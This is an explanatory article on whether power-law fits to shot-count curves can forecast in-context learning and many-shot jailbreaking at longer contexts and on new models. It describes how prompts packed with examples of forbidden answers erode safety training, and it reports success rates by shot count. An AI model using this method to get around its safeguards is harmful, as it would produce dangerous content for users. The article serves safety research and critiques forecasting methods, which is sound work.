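# Can power-law fits to the number of in-context examples predict longer contexts and new models?

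## What is a shot-count curve, and why extend it beyond the data?

A shot-count curve shows how a language model's behaviour changes as its prompt contains more worked examples. The prompt is the text that a user or program gives the model to continue. Models read and write text in tokens, which are pieces about the size of a short word or part of a longer one. The context window is the largest number of tokens a model can take in at once. Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* equates 200,000 tokens with about 500 pages.

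Suppose a model has to label sentences from hotel reviews "blue" if they are about the room and "green" if they are about the staff. The prompt can explain the rule or give labelled examples, such as "The bed was too soft" (blue) and "The porter found my umbrella" (green), followed by a new sentence to label. Each labelled example is one shot. With no shots or explanation, the model has no basis for choosing a colour. With two or three shots it may choose correctly fairly often, and with fifty it will probably label nearly every new sentence correctly. Its weights, the numbers set by training, don't change. Improvement that comes only from examples in the prompt is called in-context learning. Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, call the relation between this learning and the number of examples the "ICL curve".

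Much of the interest in these curves comes from many-shot jailbreaking, in which a prompt full of examples of unwanted behaviour weakens the effect of a model's safety training. Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024) treats the attack as a special case of in-context learning.

### Two things to plot

The horizontal axis of the curve is the number of shots. For the vertical axis researchers mostly use one of two measures.

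The success rate is easier to picture. A researcher samples many responses at a given number of shots, and a person or another model judges what share of them show the behaviour. For the hotel sentences, the judge only has to check the colour.

The other measure is negative log-likelihood, or NLL. The researcher picks one answer in advance and takes minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives it. A probability of 100% has an NLL of 0, 95% is about 0.05, 50% is about 0.69, 10% is about 2.3 and 1% is about 4.6. A lower NLL means the answer is more likely, and each increase of about 2.3 divides its probability by ten.

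If the answer has several tokens, its NLL is the sum of the tokens' NLLs. For example, if the model assigns a 90% probability to each token of a 50-token reply, each token contributes about 0.105, the total is about 5.3, and the probability of that exact reply is only about half a percent. The model may still be almost certain to express the same answer in other words, so the NLL of a long answer does not convert into a success rate the way the NLL of a one-word label does. The curve plots the average NLL over many final questions and many draws of the examples before them.

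*Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus and colleagues, 2024) uses NLL because it registers change while the behaviour is still very rare. Suppose the chance of some answer rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 as the prompt gets longer. A hundred sampled responses would most likely not include that answer at either length, giving a success rate of zero both times, while the NLL would fall from 9.2 to 6.9.

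### The power law

The formula that Anil and colleagues fitted to their NLL curves is a power law with a constant added:

NLL = C·n^(−α) + K

Here n is the number of shots. The exponent α sets how fast the NLL falls. K is the floor, the level the NLL approaches as n grows without limit. C is the intercept. The curve's height at one shot is C + K, which equals C when the floor is zero. Anil and colleagues read the intercept loosely as the likelihood of the behaviour with no examples, but the formula has no finite value at zero shots. Other formulas can produce similar-looking curves, and Arora and colleagues compare several.

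When K is zero, taking logarithms of both sides gives log NLL = log C − α·log n, which is a straight line with slope −α. This is why people draw these curves on log-log axes, where equal distances stand for equal multiples. Multiplying the number of shots by a given factor divides the NLL by a constant factor, wherever on the curve you start. Halving the NLL takes four times as many shots if α is 0.5, and 1,024 times as many if α is 0.1.

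With a positive floor, the line curves. The table compares two invented curves that both have an exponent of 0.5 and start at an NLL of 4. Each probability is for a single answer with the corresponding NLL.

| Shots | NLL with floor 0 (C = 4) | Probability | NLL with floor 0.1 (C = 3.9) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00 | 2% | 4.00 | 2% |
| 16 | 1.00 | 37% | 1.08 | 34% |
| 256 | 0.25 | 78% | 0.34 | 71% |
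| 4,096 | 0.063 | 94% | 0.161 | 85% |
| 65,536 | 0.016 | 98% | 0.115 | 89% |

Each row has 16 times as many shots as the one above it. With no floor, each step down the table divides the NLL by exactly four. With a floor of 0.1, the successive steps divide it by 3.7, 3.1, 2.1 and 1.4, so on log-log axes the straight line becomes a curve that levels off.

To forecast how many shots will bring the NLL down to a target L, we solve the formula for n, which gives n = (C/(L − K))^(1/α), provided that L is above the floor. For a target of 0.05, or a probability of about 95%, the curve without a floor gives 80², or 6,400, shots. The curve with a floor of 0.1 gives no answer, because its probability never rises above about 90%. Yet at 16 shots the two curves are less than 8% apart, so someone who stopped testing there could easily mistake one for the other.

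The same equation shows why safety researchers care more about the exponent than the intercept. If extra training doubles C on the floorless curve from 4 to 8, reaching the target takes 25,600 shots instead of 6,400. If the training halves the exponent instead, it takes about 41 million shots, far more than any current context window could hold. Anil and colleagues wanted a defence that brings the exponent close to zero, because raising the intercept only means that a prompt must be longer to work.

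### Why not just measure?

Instead of extending a curve, one can run the longer prompt, and for many purposes that is the right choice. But prompts can now be very long. Anthropic's tests in 2024 went up to 256 shots, and Anil and colleagues report prompts of about 70,000 tokens. If a hotel sentence and its label take 15 tokens, a window of a million tokens has space for more than 65,000 shots.

As of early December 2026, the leading models have context windows of about a million tokens. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra has a window of 1,050,000 tokens, of which at most 922,000 can be input, according to TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra*. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists the same limits for an earlier model. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (Max, Default Fallback) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis* gives a million for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, and ModelIndex.ai's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) gives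 1.05 million for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Examples can't fill the whole window, because it also has to hold the model's answer and any reasoning it writes first, as Anthropic's developer documentation explains for Claude and 杨 (2026), in *谷歌 Gemini 4 Argon 上线，输出词元上限 100 万个*, reports for Gemini.

Context windows grew from about 4,000 tokens at the start of 2023 to a million or more in some models by April 2024. The maximum for leading models has changed much less since then, but default lengths have kept growing. In October 2026 OpenAI raised the default for GPT-6.1 Sol from 272,000 to 500,000 tokens in its products Codex and Work, with a maximum of a million. Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI said that further increases would follow, according to IT之家's *OpenAI宣布GPT-6.1 Sol默认上下文长度从272k提升至500k* (2026).

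Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists a price of $8 per million input tokens, so one prompt that fills such a window costs about $8. A full prompt would cost about $2 on Gemini 4 Argon at its list price. GPT-6.2 Astra also starts at $8 per million, but OpenAI doubles the input price for the whole request once the input passes 272,000 tokens, so the longest possible prompt costs about $14.75. Measuring a success rate takes many such prompts. With 200 test questions, each preceded by a fresh draw of examples, a single point at the far end of the curve costs around $2,950 on GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with about 40 cents for the point at 16 shots.

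OpenAI halves the price for batch jobs and charges far less for text it has already processed and stored. The second discount requires the same text each time, so all 200 answers would depend on one draw of examples, which may be unusual. For NLL, Anil and colleagues used a shortcut. A model's probability for each token depends only on the text before it, so one pass over a 256-shot prompt gives an NLL for the answer in every shot, which is enough to draw the whole curve. This works only if the developer lets outsiders read those probabilities. Google did not at the time, so Anil and colleagues left its models out of that comparison.

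A large developer can afford $2,950, but a university would find it harder to pay for a dozen tasks and several versions of a model. Someone also has to produce tens of thousands of distinct examples for each task.

A more important reason than money is that developers sometimes have to decide before anyone can take the measurement. They may have to settle on safety training for a model whose final window is still undecided, or want to know whether a defence that holds at today's default length will hold at twice that. Anil and colleagues present their power laws as a way to forecast how long a prompt must be to succeed. Arora and colleagues want to foresee failures of safety training and judge how much fine-tuning (further training on selected data) it would take to suppress a behaviour. They also suggest a harmless use, which is deciding after trying only a few examples whether hundreds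 would be worth the trouble.

### More shots, another task, another model

People extend shot-count curves in three directions, and each relies on something different staying fixed.

The simplest case is adding more shots on the same model, where only the length of the prompt changes and the weights, task and prompt layout stay the same. OpenAI's new default for GPT-6.1 Sol creates this case for anyone who had tested that model up to 272,000 tokens. The forecast assumes that one formula, with the same C, α and K, holds on both sides of the last measurement. For that to be true, the model must use the examples in the same way at 50,000 as it did at 500, and the later examples must be as varied and accurate as the early ones. Developers' own figures on long inputs are not much help here. Google Cloud's *Long context* cites retrieval above 99% for Gemini, but finding a passage in a long text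 is a different task from working out a rule from thousands of examples.

The weaker claim about extending a curve to another task is that the new task will also follow a power law, with its own constants. Anthropic's finding that harmless tasks show the same kind of power law as many-shot jailbreaking supports this claim. It saves little work, because someone still has to measure several points on the new task before fitting its curve. A stronger claim is that the exponent will also be the same. If it is, and the floor is zero, a single measurement on the new task fixes the whole curve. The intercept is the least likely constant to carry over, partly because NLL adds up over tokens, so a task with 50-token answers will usually start at a much higher NLL than one with one-word labels, regardless of how much the model learns from the examples.

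A new model, such as a larger one or the same one after another round of safety training, has different weights, so any of the power law's constants may change. A forecast must therefore assume either that the constants are the same in both models or that they change by a known rule, such as a trend in the exponent across smaller models of the same family. Such a rule is a second fitted curve, usually based on fewer points than the first, so the forecast includes errors from both fits.

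In practice, a forecast often extends to a longer context and a new model at once. In Anthropic's chat product, Claude Fable 5 has a window of 500,000 tokens and Claude Fable 5.1 has a million. A user who measured a curve on Fable 5 there and extends it to 900,000 tokens on Fable 5.1 is changing both the length and the model. If the forecast fails, the user can't tell from the failure alone which assumption was wrong.

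## What did the original many-shot study measure and fit?

Forecasts of this kind go back to a study of many-shot jailbreaking that Anil and colleagues released in April 2024 and revised for NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, later that year. They tested Anthropic's Claude 2.0, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2, and Mistral 7B. Most of the experiments used only Claude 2.0, and the comparison of all five models used only one kind of test.

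### Test sets and measures

The test set closest to real misuse consists of requests that AI companies' usage policies forbid. It has four categories: violent or hateful content, deception, discrimination, and illegal or regulated goods. Anil and colleagues collected about 2,500 requests per category and checked 200 in each by hand. Answers that comply with these requests range from a sentence to a few paragraphs.

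A much simpler test set consists of yes/no questions about personality traits such as psychopathy and narcissism, and the unwanted behaviour is to answer as a person with that trait would. The third test set has 568 harmless questions of the sort people ask an assistant every day, and the unwanted behaviour is to insult the person asking. In most experiments the shots came from the same set as the final question, so the curves mainly describe how a model behaves after seeing many examples of the same kind of question.

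The study used Claude 2.0 itself to label responses when measuring the success rate on forbidden requests. Its labels matched human labels on about 98% of 2,000 test responses. The study also used it to identify replies that contained insults.

Anil and colleagues arranged the measurements so that neighbouring shot counts shared nearly all their final questions. This avoids comparing easy questions at one length with hard ones at another, but they acknowledge that it introduces some bias. It also makes the curves look smoother, because an unusual batch of questions would shift a whole stretch of the curve up or down together instead of producing scatter that a reader could notice. A smooth curve is therefore weaker evidence of accuracy here than it would be if each point came from a new set of questions.

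### Results on Claude 2.0

Anil and colleagues summarise the results on Claude 2.0 by saying that 5 shots have no effect at all, while 256 work consistently. These are their success rates for the forbidden requests:

| Shots | Violent or hateful | Deception | Discrimination | Illegal or regulated goods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% |
| 8 | 0.4% | 1.2% | 0.8% | 0% |
| 16 | 0% | 5.9% | 2.0% | 0.4% |
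| 32 | 3.9% | 18.4% | 8.2% | 11.7% |
| 64 | 13.7% | 36.7% | 33.2% | 31.3% |
| 128 | 28.9% | 51.2% | 64.5% | 39.8% |
| 205 | 39.1% | 72.7% | 67.6% | 57.4% |

The statement about 5 shots fits this table. All the published rates are whole multiples of 1/256, so each probably comes from 256 responses. A rate of 0.4% would then be a single response, which could easily be a mistake by the judge. The table stops at 205 shots, where Claude 2.0 still refused more than half of the violent or hateful requests, so "consistently" is a little strong for the high end.

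Insults became common after far fewer shots. Their rate passed 50% at around 8 shots, so 5 shots almost certainly had some effect, and it passed 90% at 256. On the personality questions, Claude 2.0 adopted the tested traits almost completely by about 128 shots. The other four models did the same on the psychopathy questions, although Llama 2's 4,096-token context window limited how many shots it could take.

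Anil and colleagues also report that the success rate on forbidden requests did not plateau in prompts of up to nearly 70,000 tokens. The table supports this for most categories. Between 128 and 205 shots, the rate rose by 21 percentage points for deception and by 18 for illegal or regulated goods. The rate for discrimination rose by only 3 points. With 256 responses, a rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 6 points either way, so the discrimination rate may have been levelling off or still climbing.

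Up to 8 shots, these success rates give no sign of the later rates of 39% to 73%, but the NLL for the same requests starts to fall from the first shots.

### The evidence for a power law

Anil and colleagues found that the formula NLL = C·n^(−α) + K described the curves on all three test sets. Their evidence is mostly visual. On log-log axes, the measured points fall roughly along straight lines, both for the five models on the psychopathy questions and for Claude 2.0 on the rest. They saw the same pattern on six public sets of ordinary questions about logic, general knowledge and common sense, using the base model behind Claude 2.0, before it was trained to be an assistant. They also note that Xiong and colleagues (2023) had found a power law between a model's average error per token and the amount of text before that token, and they sketch a simplified model of attention that would produce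 a power law.

The most convincing evidence is that the straight lines recur across tasks, which makes them unlikely to be a quirk of one dataset. They are also unlikely to come from safety training, which the base model never had.

However, a straight line is stronger evidence for a power law when it covers a wider range of values. The plotted NLLs for the psychopathy questions cover several powers of ten, and few simple formulas would stay straight over that range. For the forbidden requests, the NLLs lie between roughly 400 and 560, over 1 to about 64 shots. Even a curve that fell from 560 to 400 over those shots would have an exponent of only about 0.08, assuming a floor of zero. Many gently falling curves look straight on log-log axes over such a small drop. The NLL curves for these requests also end well before the success rates do, so the table's rows for 128 and 205 shots have no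 matching NLL measurements.

The claim is also loose enough that a single curve would have to behave very oddly to count against the formula. Anil and colleagues write that all five models they compare "enter a linear regime in the log-log plot with enough shots", but they give no rule for deciding where that regime begins. If the first few points miss the line, one can say the model had not yet seen enough shots, and if the last few flatten out, one can attribute that to the floor, K. An appendix addresses the low end with a bounded variant of the power law that fits small shot counts better.

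Neither version of the paper tabulates the fitted constants or reports how closely the formula fits the points. The curves also have no error bars. In the checklist for the NeurIPS version, Anil and colleagues defend leaving them out by saying that, with a fixed computing budget, they thought it more valuable to show the same trend on several datasets than to measure it very precisely on one.

That is a sensible trade for showing that a regularity exists, but a forecast depends on the fitted values. If the NLL is 500 at one shot and the floor is zero, the formula predicts an NLL of 300 at about 590 shots when α is 0.08, and at about 1,480 when α is 0.07. Without error bars, a reader can't tell whether the data could distinguish those two exponents. Outsiders can't refit the curves to find out, because most of the experiments used proprietary models and data.

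### The forecasting claim

The April preprint and the NeurIPS version both claim, in the same words, that these power laws can forecast the necessary prompt length, but neither tests this claim.

Neither version tests a fit by predicting results for longer prompts that were left out of it, and neither gives a numerical forecast for any length beyond its data. The psychopathy curves would have allowed such a test without new experiments. One could fit the formula to the points up to 64 shots, predict the NLL at 128 and compare the prediction with the measurement. When Anil and colleagues describe the scaling as predictable, they mean that a simple formula describes points they had already measured.

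The claim also needs a link between NLL and success, which the formula doesn't supply. Success means that the model shows the behaviour often, but the formula gives the NLL of particular answers, and Anil and colleagues don't say what NLL counts as success. The mismatch is largest for the long answers to forbidden requests. At 64 shots, their NLL was still around 400 or higher, which corresponds to a probability with more than 170 zeros after the decimal point. Yet Claude 2.0 gave harmful answers to between 14% and 37% of the requests with that many shots. These answers were different from the ones chosen in advance, and the fitted curve doesn't show how often the model gives them.

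Such a forecast would have to extrapolate far beyond the measured data to cover today's context windows. If the prompts of nearly 70,000 tokens were the ones with 205 shots, each shot averaged about 340 tokens. A million-token window would hold about 2,900 shots of that size, or 14 times as many as the longest prompt in the table.

A separate part of the team also repeated the success-rate measurements on HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests, using its own code and GPT-4 as the judge. At 128 shots, Claude 2.0 gave harmful responses to 31% of the requests, near the bottom of the 29% to 64% range for the original test set. This makes it unlikely that the effect depends on one set of questions or one judge. The check doesn't test the formula, because the team measured only success rates on HarmBench, not NLL.

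### A replication on Llama 3.1

Ackerman and Panickssery (2025), in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, found the same relation between NLL and shots on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small open-weight model from Meta. They used 100 final questions per dataset and raised the number of shots from 0 to 48 in steps of two. They then fitted straight lines to the logarithm of the average NLL per token and gave confidence intervals for the slopes, which the original study had not done. These intervals show how precisely the slopes are estimated if the relation is a straight line, but they don't test whether it is one.

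The replication is only partly independent, because Panickssery also co-wrote the original paper, and the insult data and question-sampling method come from that paper. The replication's main contribution is to show the pattern on a newer model that anyone can download and measure, although over a shorter range than the original.

Ackerman and Panickssery also used a fitted slope to estimate that harmful answers would begin to appear at about 256 shots in a version of the model they had retrained to resist the effect. They did not test this estimate, which would have required a prompt of some 32,000 tokens, about four times the 8,192-token window they give for the model. They acknowledge that the slope might change at shot counts they couldn't reach, but argue against this because Anil and colleagues saw no such change on larger models, even at hundreds of shots. The case for extending the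 line fitted to Llama therefore rests partly on curves from other models, which the original study had not tested as forecasts either.

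## Is the curve a power law or something that resembles one?

A fitted curve is a safer guide to longer prompts if there is a reason for its shape. In an appendix, Anil and colleagues give a toy model, simple enough to solve on paper, in which averaging over the shots produces a power law. Other researchers start from Bayes' theorem and get curves that can look much the same over the measured range but then fall far more steeply.

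### Averaging over the shots

Most language models are transformers. Each token has a vector, which is a list of numbers that successive layers update. An attention head moves information between tokens. It takes a weighted average of the vectors at earlier tokens and adds the result to a later token's vector. The weights are positive and sum to one.

The toy model assumes that everything a language model learns from its shots passes through one such head. For example, a prompt might pair things with their colours (banana: yellow, grass: green, blood: red) and end with "sky:". Early layers condense each shot into a vector at the end of that shot. The head averages these vectors, and later layers combine the average with the word "sky" to produce a probability for each possible answer.

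The head gives every shot the same weight. It also gives some weight to the marker that opens every prompt. If this marker counts for as much as c shots, its weight is c/(n + c) and each shot's weight is 1/(n + c). Write v₀ for the marker's vector and v₁ to vₙ for the vectors of the shots. The head's output after n shots is then

hₙ = [c/(n + c)]·v₀ + [n/(n + c)]·(average of v₁ to vₙ)

As n grows, the marker's share shrinks towards zero and the output approaches v, the long-run average of the shot vectors.

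Suppose all the shots are identical, as in a prompt that repeats one word. Every shot vector then equals v, and hₙ differs from v only because of the marker. The gap, hₙ − v, is [c/(n + c)]·(v₀ − v). If c is 4, the marker's share is 50% at 4 shots, 10% at 36 and 1% at 396. Once n is much larger than c, multiplying the number of shots by ten shrinks the gap to about a tenth, so the exponent is 1.

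If the shots vary, each vector is the sum of a shared part ("name the colour") and a part specific to that shot ("say red"). Averaging partly cancels the specific parts, but by the central limit theorem, the average of n independent draws typically differs from the true mean by an amount proportional to 1/√n. For large n, this error is larger than the marker's contribution, which shrinks as 1/n. The April 2024 version of the study therefore gives varied shots an exponent of 1/2.

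If the later layers respond smoothly to the vector hₙ, a small shift in it causes a proportional shift in the answer's probability. The NLL then also shifts in proportion, provided that the limiting probability is not zero. This gives NLL ≈ C·n^(−α) + K, where K is minus the log of the limiting probability.

Anil and colleagues changed the exponent for varied shots in the NeurIPS version. To a first approximation, the quirks of particular shots raise the probability as much as they lower it, so these shifts cancel in an average over many draws. The remaining effect comes from the curvature of the response and depends on the square of the deviation the quirks cause. That deviation shrinks as 1/√n, so its square shrinks as 1/n. The average over many varied prompts therefore has an exponent of 1, as with exact repetition, while the scatter of individual prompts around that average shrinks as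 1/√n. Shot-count curves plot averages, so the relevant exponent is 1.

The algebra doesn't determine the sign of C, so the toy model explains how quickly a curve approaches its limit but not why examples make the behaviour more likely.

The derivation also relies on strong assumptions besides the single head. The head must give a shot from 100,000 tokens back the same weight as the most recent one. The shot vectors must be independent draws from one distribution, so reading the first 500 shots can't change how the model condenses the next. The derivation also requires n to be large but doesn't specify how large. Anil and colleagues left tests of the mechanism to future work.

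Measurements inside models support part of this picture. Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *From Compression to Expansion*, measured the internal vectors of several open models on simple tasks, such as giving the next letter of the alphabet. Early layers condensed the shots into a compact representation of the task, and later layers used it to produce the answer. More shots made the representation more compact. However, a wrong example late in the prompt disturbed it more than an early one did, which is hard to reconcile with weighting all shots equally. If recent shots count for more, the number of shots that effectively enter the average may stop growing, and the curve would flatten earlier than the toy model predicts. Jiang and colleagues also found the pattern in Mamba, which has no attention heads, so the pattern alone is weak evidence for an averaging head.

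### Formulas with a finite start

A model has some NLL for an answer even when its prompt contains no examples, but the plain power law has no finite value there. The bounded power law that Anil and colleagues tried for small shot counts solves this:

NLL = C·(1 + n/n_c)^(−α) + K

The formula equals C + K with no shots and falls toward K as the number of shots grows. The extra constant, n_c, is roughly the number of shots at which the power law begins. The curve is nearly flat far below n_c, but far above it the 1 in the brackets hardly matters and the formula becomes a plain power law.

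When the floor is zero, the slope on log-log axes is −α·n/(n + n_c). The curve has half its final steepness at n_c shots and 90% of that steepness at nine times n_c. A straight line fitted to points near n_c will therefore underestimate the exponent.

Anil and colleagues concede that the bounded version may fit well simply because it has one more constant to adjust. Arora and colleagues point out that it also came without a theoretical justification. For a curve that levels off at both ends, they turned to the logistic function, the standard S-shaped curve. With the logarithm of n as its input, it becomes

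NLL = C/(1 + (n/n_c)^α) + K

The paper's overview of formulas prints the exponent with a minus sign, which would make the NLL rise with more shots. In the version it gives for fitting, the NLL falls, as it should.

Like the bounded power law, the logistic curve has limits C + K and K and becomes a power law at large n. The two formulas are identical when α is 1 and otherwise differ mainly in how the curve moves away from its starting level.

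So these formulas have the same general shape as the plain power law at large numbers of examples, but they can still give very different forecasts if the measurements stop too early. The table shows two invented curves that fall from 560 at one shot to 400 at 64 shots, roughly the range of the NLLs that Anil and colleagues plotted for forbidden requests. The plain power law has an exponent of 0.08 and no floor. The bounded one has an exponent of 1, an n_c of 8 and a floor of 377.

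| Shots | Plain power law | Bounded power law |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 560 | 560 |
| 4 | 501 | 514 |
| 16 | 447 | 446 |
| 64 | 400 | 400 |
| 2,900 | 294 | 378 |

The two curves differ by at most 3% up to 64 shots, even though one exponent is twelve times the other. A million-token window holds about 2,900 shots of 340 tokens each. At that point, the plain curve is still falling, while the bounded curve has nearly reached its floor. A gentle slope over a short range is therefore weak evidence of a small exponent.

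### Shots as evidence about the task

Arora and colleagues derive their own formula by treating the shots as evidence about which task the model has been given. Suppose the hotel sentences could belong to either of two tasks. In the target task, sentences about the room are labelled blue and sentences about the staff are labelled green. The rival task swaps the colours. Before any shots, the model assigns probability ρ to the target task. A label that follows the target rule has probability P under the target task and Q under the rival.

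By Bayes' theorem, each shot multiplies the odds of the target task by P/Q, so after n shots the odds are [ρ/(1 − ρ)]·(P/Q)^n. To predict the next label, the model averages P and Q, weighting each by the current probability of its task. The probability of the correct label works out as

pₙ = [ρ·P^(n+1) + (1 − ρ)·Q^(n+1)] / [ρ·P^n + (1 − ρ)·Q^n]

Let ρ be 1%, P 90% and Q 10%. Each shot multiplies the odds of the target task by nine. The probability of the correct label is 11% with no shots, 17% after one, 46% after two, 80% after three and 89% after four. It never goes above 90%, because the target task leaves a 10% chance of the other colour.

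Real models may learn more or less than this from each example, since examples can have many tokens and some are more informative than others. Arora and colleagues therefore replace n in the exponents with κn, where κ is a fitted efficiency. With a κ of 0.1, the probability in the hotel example reaches 46% after 20 shots instead of two. The derivation treats all shots as identical and assumes perfect updating over a fixed list of tasks, which can include more than two.

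With no shots, the formula gives ρP + (1 − ρ)Q, an average weighted by the model's initial probabilities for the two tasks. As the number of shots grows, it approaches P, so the NLL approaches a floor of −ln P. Unlike in the other formulas, the gap to this floor eventually shrinks exponentially, because each additional shot divides the remaining odds of the rival task by the same number. No power law falls that fast, because each further halving takes more shots than the one before.

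Artificial tasks with known probabilities show how large the difference is. In one setting of *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026), an ideal Bayesian predictor gave the wrong tasks an average probability of 0.503 after one example and about 0.00000001 after 64. The error of models trained on such tasks also dropped steeply with more examples.

### Evidence with diminishing returns

In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) keep the Bayesian framework but give each additional shot less weight than the one before. They tested their formula mainly on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, using yes/no personality questions and up to 128 shots.

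The formula describes the log-odds of the behaviour, ln[p/(1 − p)], where p is its probability. The log-odds are 0 when p is 50%, about 3 at 95% and about −3 at 5%. By Bayes' theorem, the log-odds after n shots are the initial log-odds, b, plus the evidence from the shots. Every shot shows the persona's answer and contradicts the alternative, so for an ideal learner the evidence would be proportional to n.

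To slow this down, Bigelow and colleagues borrow the power law. They assume that the NLL of the nth answer in the prompt exceeds its floor by A·n^(−α). Adding up these amounts over all n shots gives approximately A·n^(1−α)/(1 − α), as long as α is below 1. They divide this sum by n, which stands for the evidence an ideal learner would collect, and get a discount of γ·n^(−α), where γ is A/(1 − α). Multiplying the ideal evidence by the discount gives

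log-odds = b + γ·n^(1−α)

The discount comes from *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025), where it applied to training updates. Bigelow and colleagues carried it over to shots.

The formula above is their equation 9 without its term for steering, an intervention that adds a vector to a model's internal activations. Their equation 5 has the opposite signs. With the usual conversion from log-odds to probability, p = 1/(1 + e^(−log-odds)), equation 5 would predict that the persona becomes less likely with every shot. One derivation in their appendix uses the conversion with the sign of the log-odds flipped, which would explain the discrepancy. Equation 9 with the usual conversion gives the rising curves they measured.

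The constant α now controls how quickly the evidence added by each additional shot shrinks. When α is 0, all shots count equally, as in *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* (Zhang, Mistry and colleagues, 2026). When α is 0.5, the total evidence grows with √n, so the hundredth shot adds a twentieth as much as the first.

To compare this with a power law, we convert the log-odds into an NLL, which gives NLL = ln(1 + e^(−b−γ·n^(1−α))). Once the behaviour is likely, this is very close to e^(−b)·e^(−γ·n^(1−α)). Its slope on log-log axes is then about −γ(1 − α)·n^(1−α), which gets steeper without limit as n grows. A power law with no floor has a constant slope, so the belief-dynamics curve eventually falls faster than any such power law.

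The derivation assumes that the NLL follows a power law but arrives at an NLL that doesn't. The assumption can hold only over a limited range of shots, so it is safer to treat the formula as a flexible description of the curve than as a consequence of Bayes' theorem.

| Formula | NLL after n shots | With no shots | With unlimited shots | Final approach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power law | C·n^(−α) + K | no finite value | K | power law |
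| Bounded power law | C·(1 + n/n_c)^(−α) + K | C + K | K | power law |
| Logistic in log n | C/(1 + (n/n_c)^α) + K | C + K | K | power law |
| Bayesian, two tasks | −ln pₙ, with κn for n | −ln[ρP + (1 − ρ)Q] | −ln P | exponential |
| Belief dynamics | ln(1 + e^(−b−γ·n^(1−α))) | ln(1 + e^(−b)) | 0 | faster than any power law |

### The same points, different forecasts

Suppose a model's true log-odds are −3 + 0.75√n. A researcher who doesn't know this measures the NLL at 16 and 64 shots and draws a power law with no floor through the two points.

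| Shots | True log-odds | True NLL | Power law through 16 and 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.25 | 2.35 | 141 |
| 4 | −1.5 | 1.70 | 9.9 |
| 16 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 64 | 3 | 0.049 | 0.049 |
| 256 | 9 | 0.00012 | 0.0034 |

Between 16 and 64 shots, the NLL falls by a factor of about 14, which corresponds to an exponent of 1.9. The power law therefore predicts another 14-fold drop by 256 shots, to about 0.0034. The true value is about 0.00012, which is 28 times lower. If the task were labelling hotel sentences, a researcher relying on the power law would expect 34 mistakes in 10,000 sentences and find about one. A test of a few hundred sentences would probably not reveal the difference.

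The choice of formula matters more when the measurements stop before the behaviour is common. Suppose the researcher had measured only at 4 and 16 shots. A power law through those points reaches a probability of 95% at about 890 shots, while the true curve gets there at about 63. A developer who used this forecast to judge the safety of a 500-shot prompt would underestimate the probability of the behaviour.

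Measuring at more shot counts would help distinguish a power law from a curve that resembles one, as long as the researcher doesn't discard the points at low shot counts as too early. In the table, the power law's prediction at one shot differs from the true NLL by a factor of 60.

The formulas differ in how much evidence later shots add. If the log-odds grow in proportion to n, the NLL eventually falls exponentially. If they grow with the logarithm of n, so that every doubling of the shots adds the same amount, the NLL eventually follows a power law. Growth with √n lies in between. If the log-odds are 0 at 16 shots and 3 at 64, as in the table, then at 256 shots they reach 6 with logarithmic growth, 9 with √n growth and 15 with linear growth. The corresponding NLLs are about 0.0025, 0.00012 and 0.0000003.

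The best evidence for logarithmic growth is the psychopathy curves of Anil and colleagues, which look roughly straight over several powers of ten. A curve like the one in the example would bend visibly over that range, its slope steepening from about −1 at 16 shots to −6 at 256. But when α is close to 1, n^(1−α) grows almost like a logarithm, so the belief-dynamics formula can also give a curve that looks straight. An average over many questions can also look like a power law when none of the individual curves is one. *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026) derives a case in which rare situations produce this effect.

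The close fits that Bigelow and colleagues report do little to settle whether the curve is a power law, because the fits and plots use probabilities. On that scale, 99.7% and 99.99% are almost the same point, so the results mostly test the middle of the curve, where the behaviour goes from rare to common. They also chose question sets on which they expected the model to get close to 100% within 128 shots. A task that a model learns more slowly might follow a different curve.

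A floor would make the curves even harder to tell apart at high shot counts. With a floor of 0.01 added to both curves in the example, the values at 256 shots become 0.0134 and 0.0101, and ordinary measurement noise could hide the gap.

### Does the toy model miss the real mechanism?

Arora and colleagues argue that formulas that level off at both ends fit real language models better than the plain power law, which levels off at only one end and is the only form the toy model predicts.

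The argument applies only to an approximation of the toy model. In the model itself, with no shots, the opening marker receives all of the head's weight, so the output is v₀ and the NLL is finite. The NLL becomes infinite at zero shots only if one simplifies c/(n + c) to c/n, which is valid only when n is much larger than c. The derivation is for the limit of many shots and doesn't cover the first few.

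If the shots are identical and the NLL changes in proportion to the gap between hₙ and v, however large the gap, the exact version gives NLL = C/(1 + n/c) + K, which is one of the formulas that Arora and colleagues prefer. It is the bounded power law with an exponent of 1 and n_c equal to c, and also their logistic curve with an exponent of 1. Good fits by these formulas are therefore no evidence against the toy model. Their advantage over the other formulas is also slight, since most of the differences between formulas on real models were not statistically significant.

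The exponents are a more serious problem for the revised toy model. For large n, it gives an exponent of 1 for every task and model, yet Anil and colleagues report larger exponents for larger models. Those fits may cover shot counts too small for the limit to apply, and the invented curves that fall from 560 to 400 show how an exponent of 1 can look like 0.08. But c may differ between models and tasks, and the toy model doesn't specify its value, so almost any gently falling curve is compatible with the model.

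Measurements inside a model would be a stricter test. Researchers could check whether a single head carries the information from the shots, whether its weight on the opening marker falls as c/(n + c), and whether it still weights distant and recent shots equally in prompts with thousands of them.

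## Does a fitted average predict how often the behaviour occurs?

Even a formula that predicted the NLL correctly at every length would not predict how often the model shows the behaviour, because the NLL measures how likely the model is to give one particular answer, and a judge would accept many other answers as showing the behaviour. The curve is also an average over many questions, and the NLL may differ widely between them.

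### One answer among many

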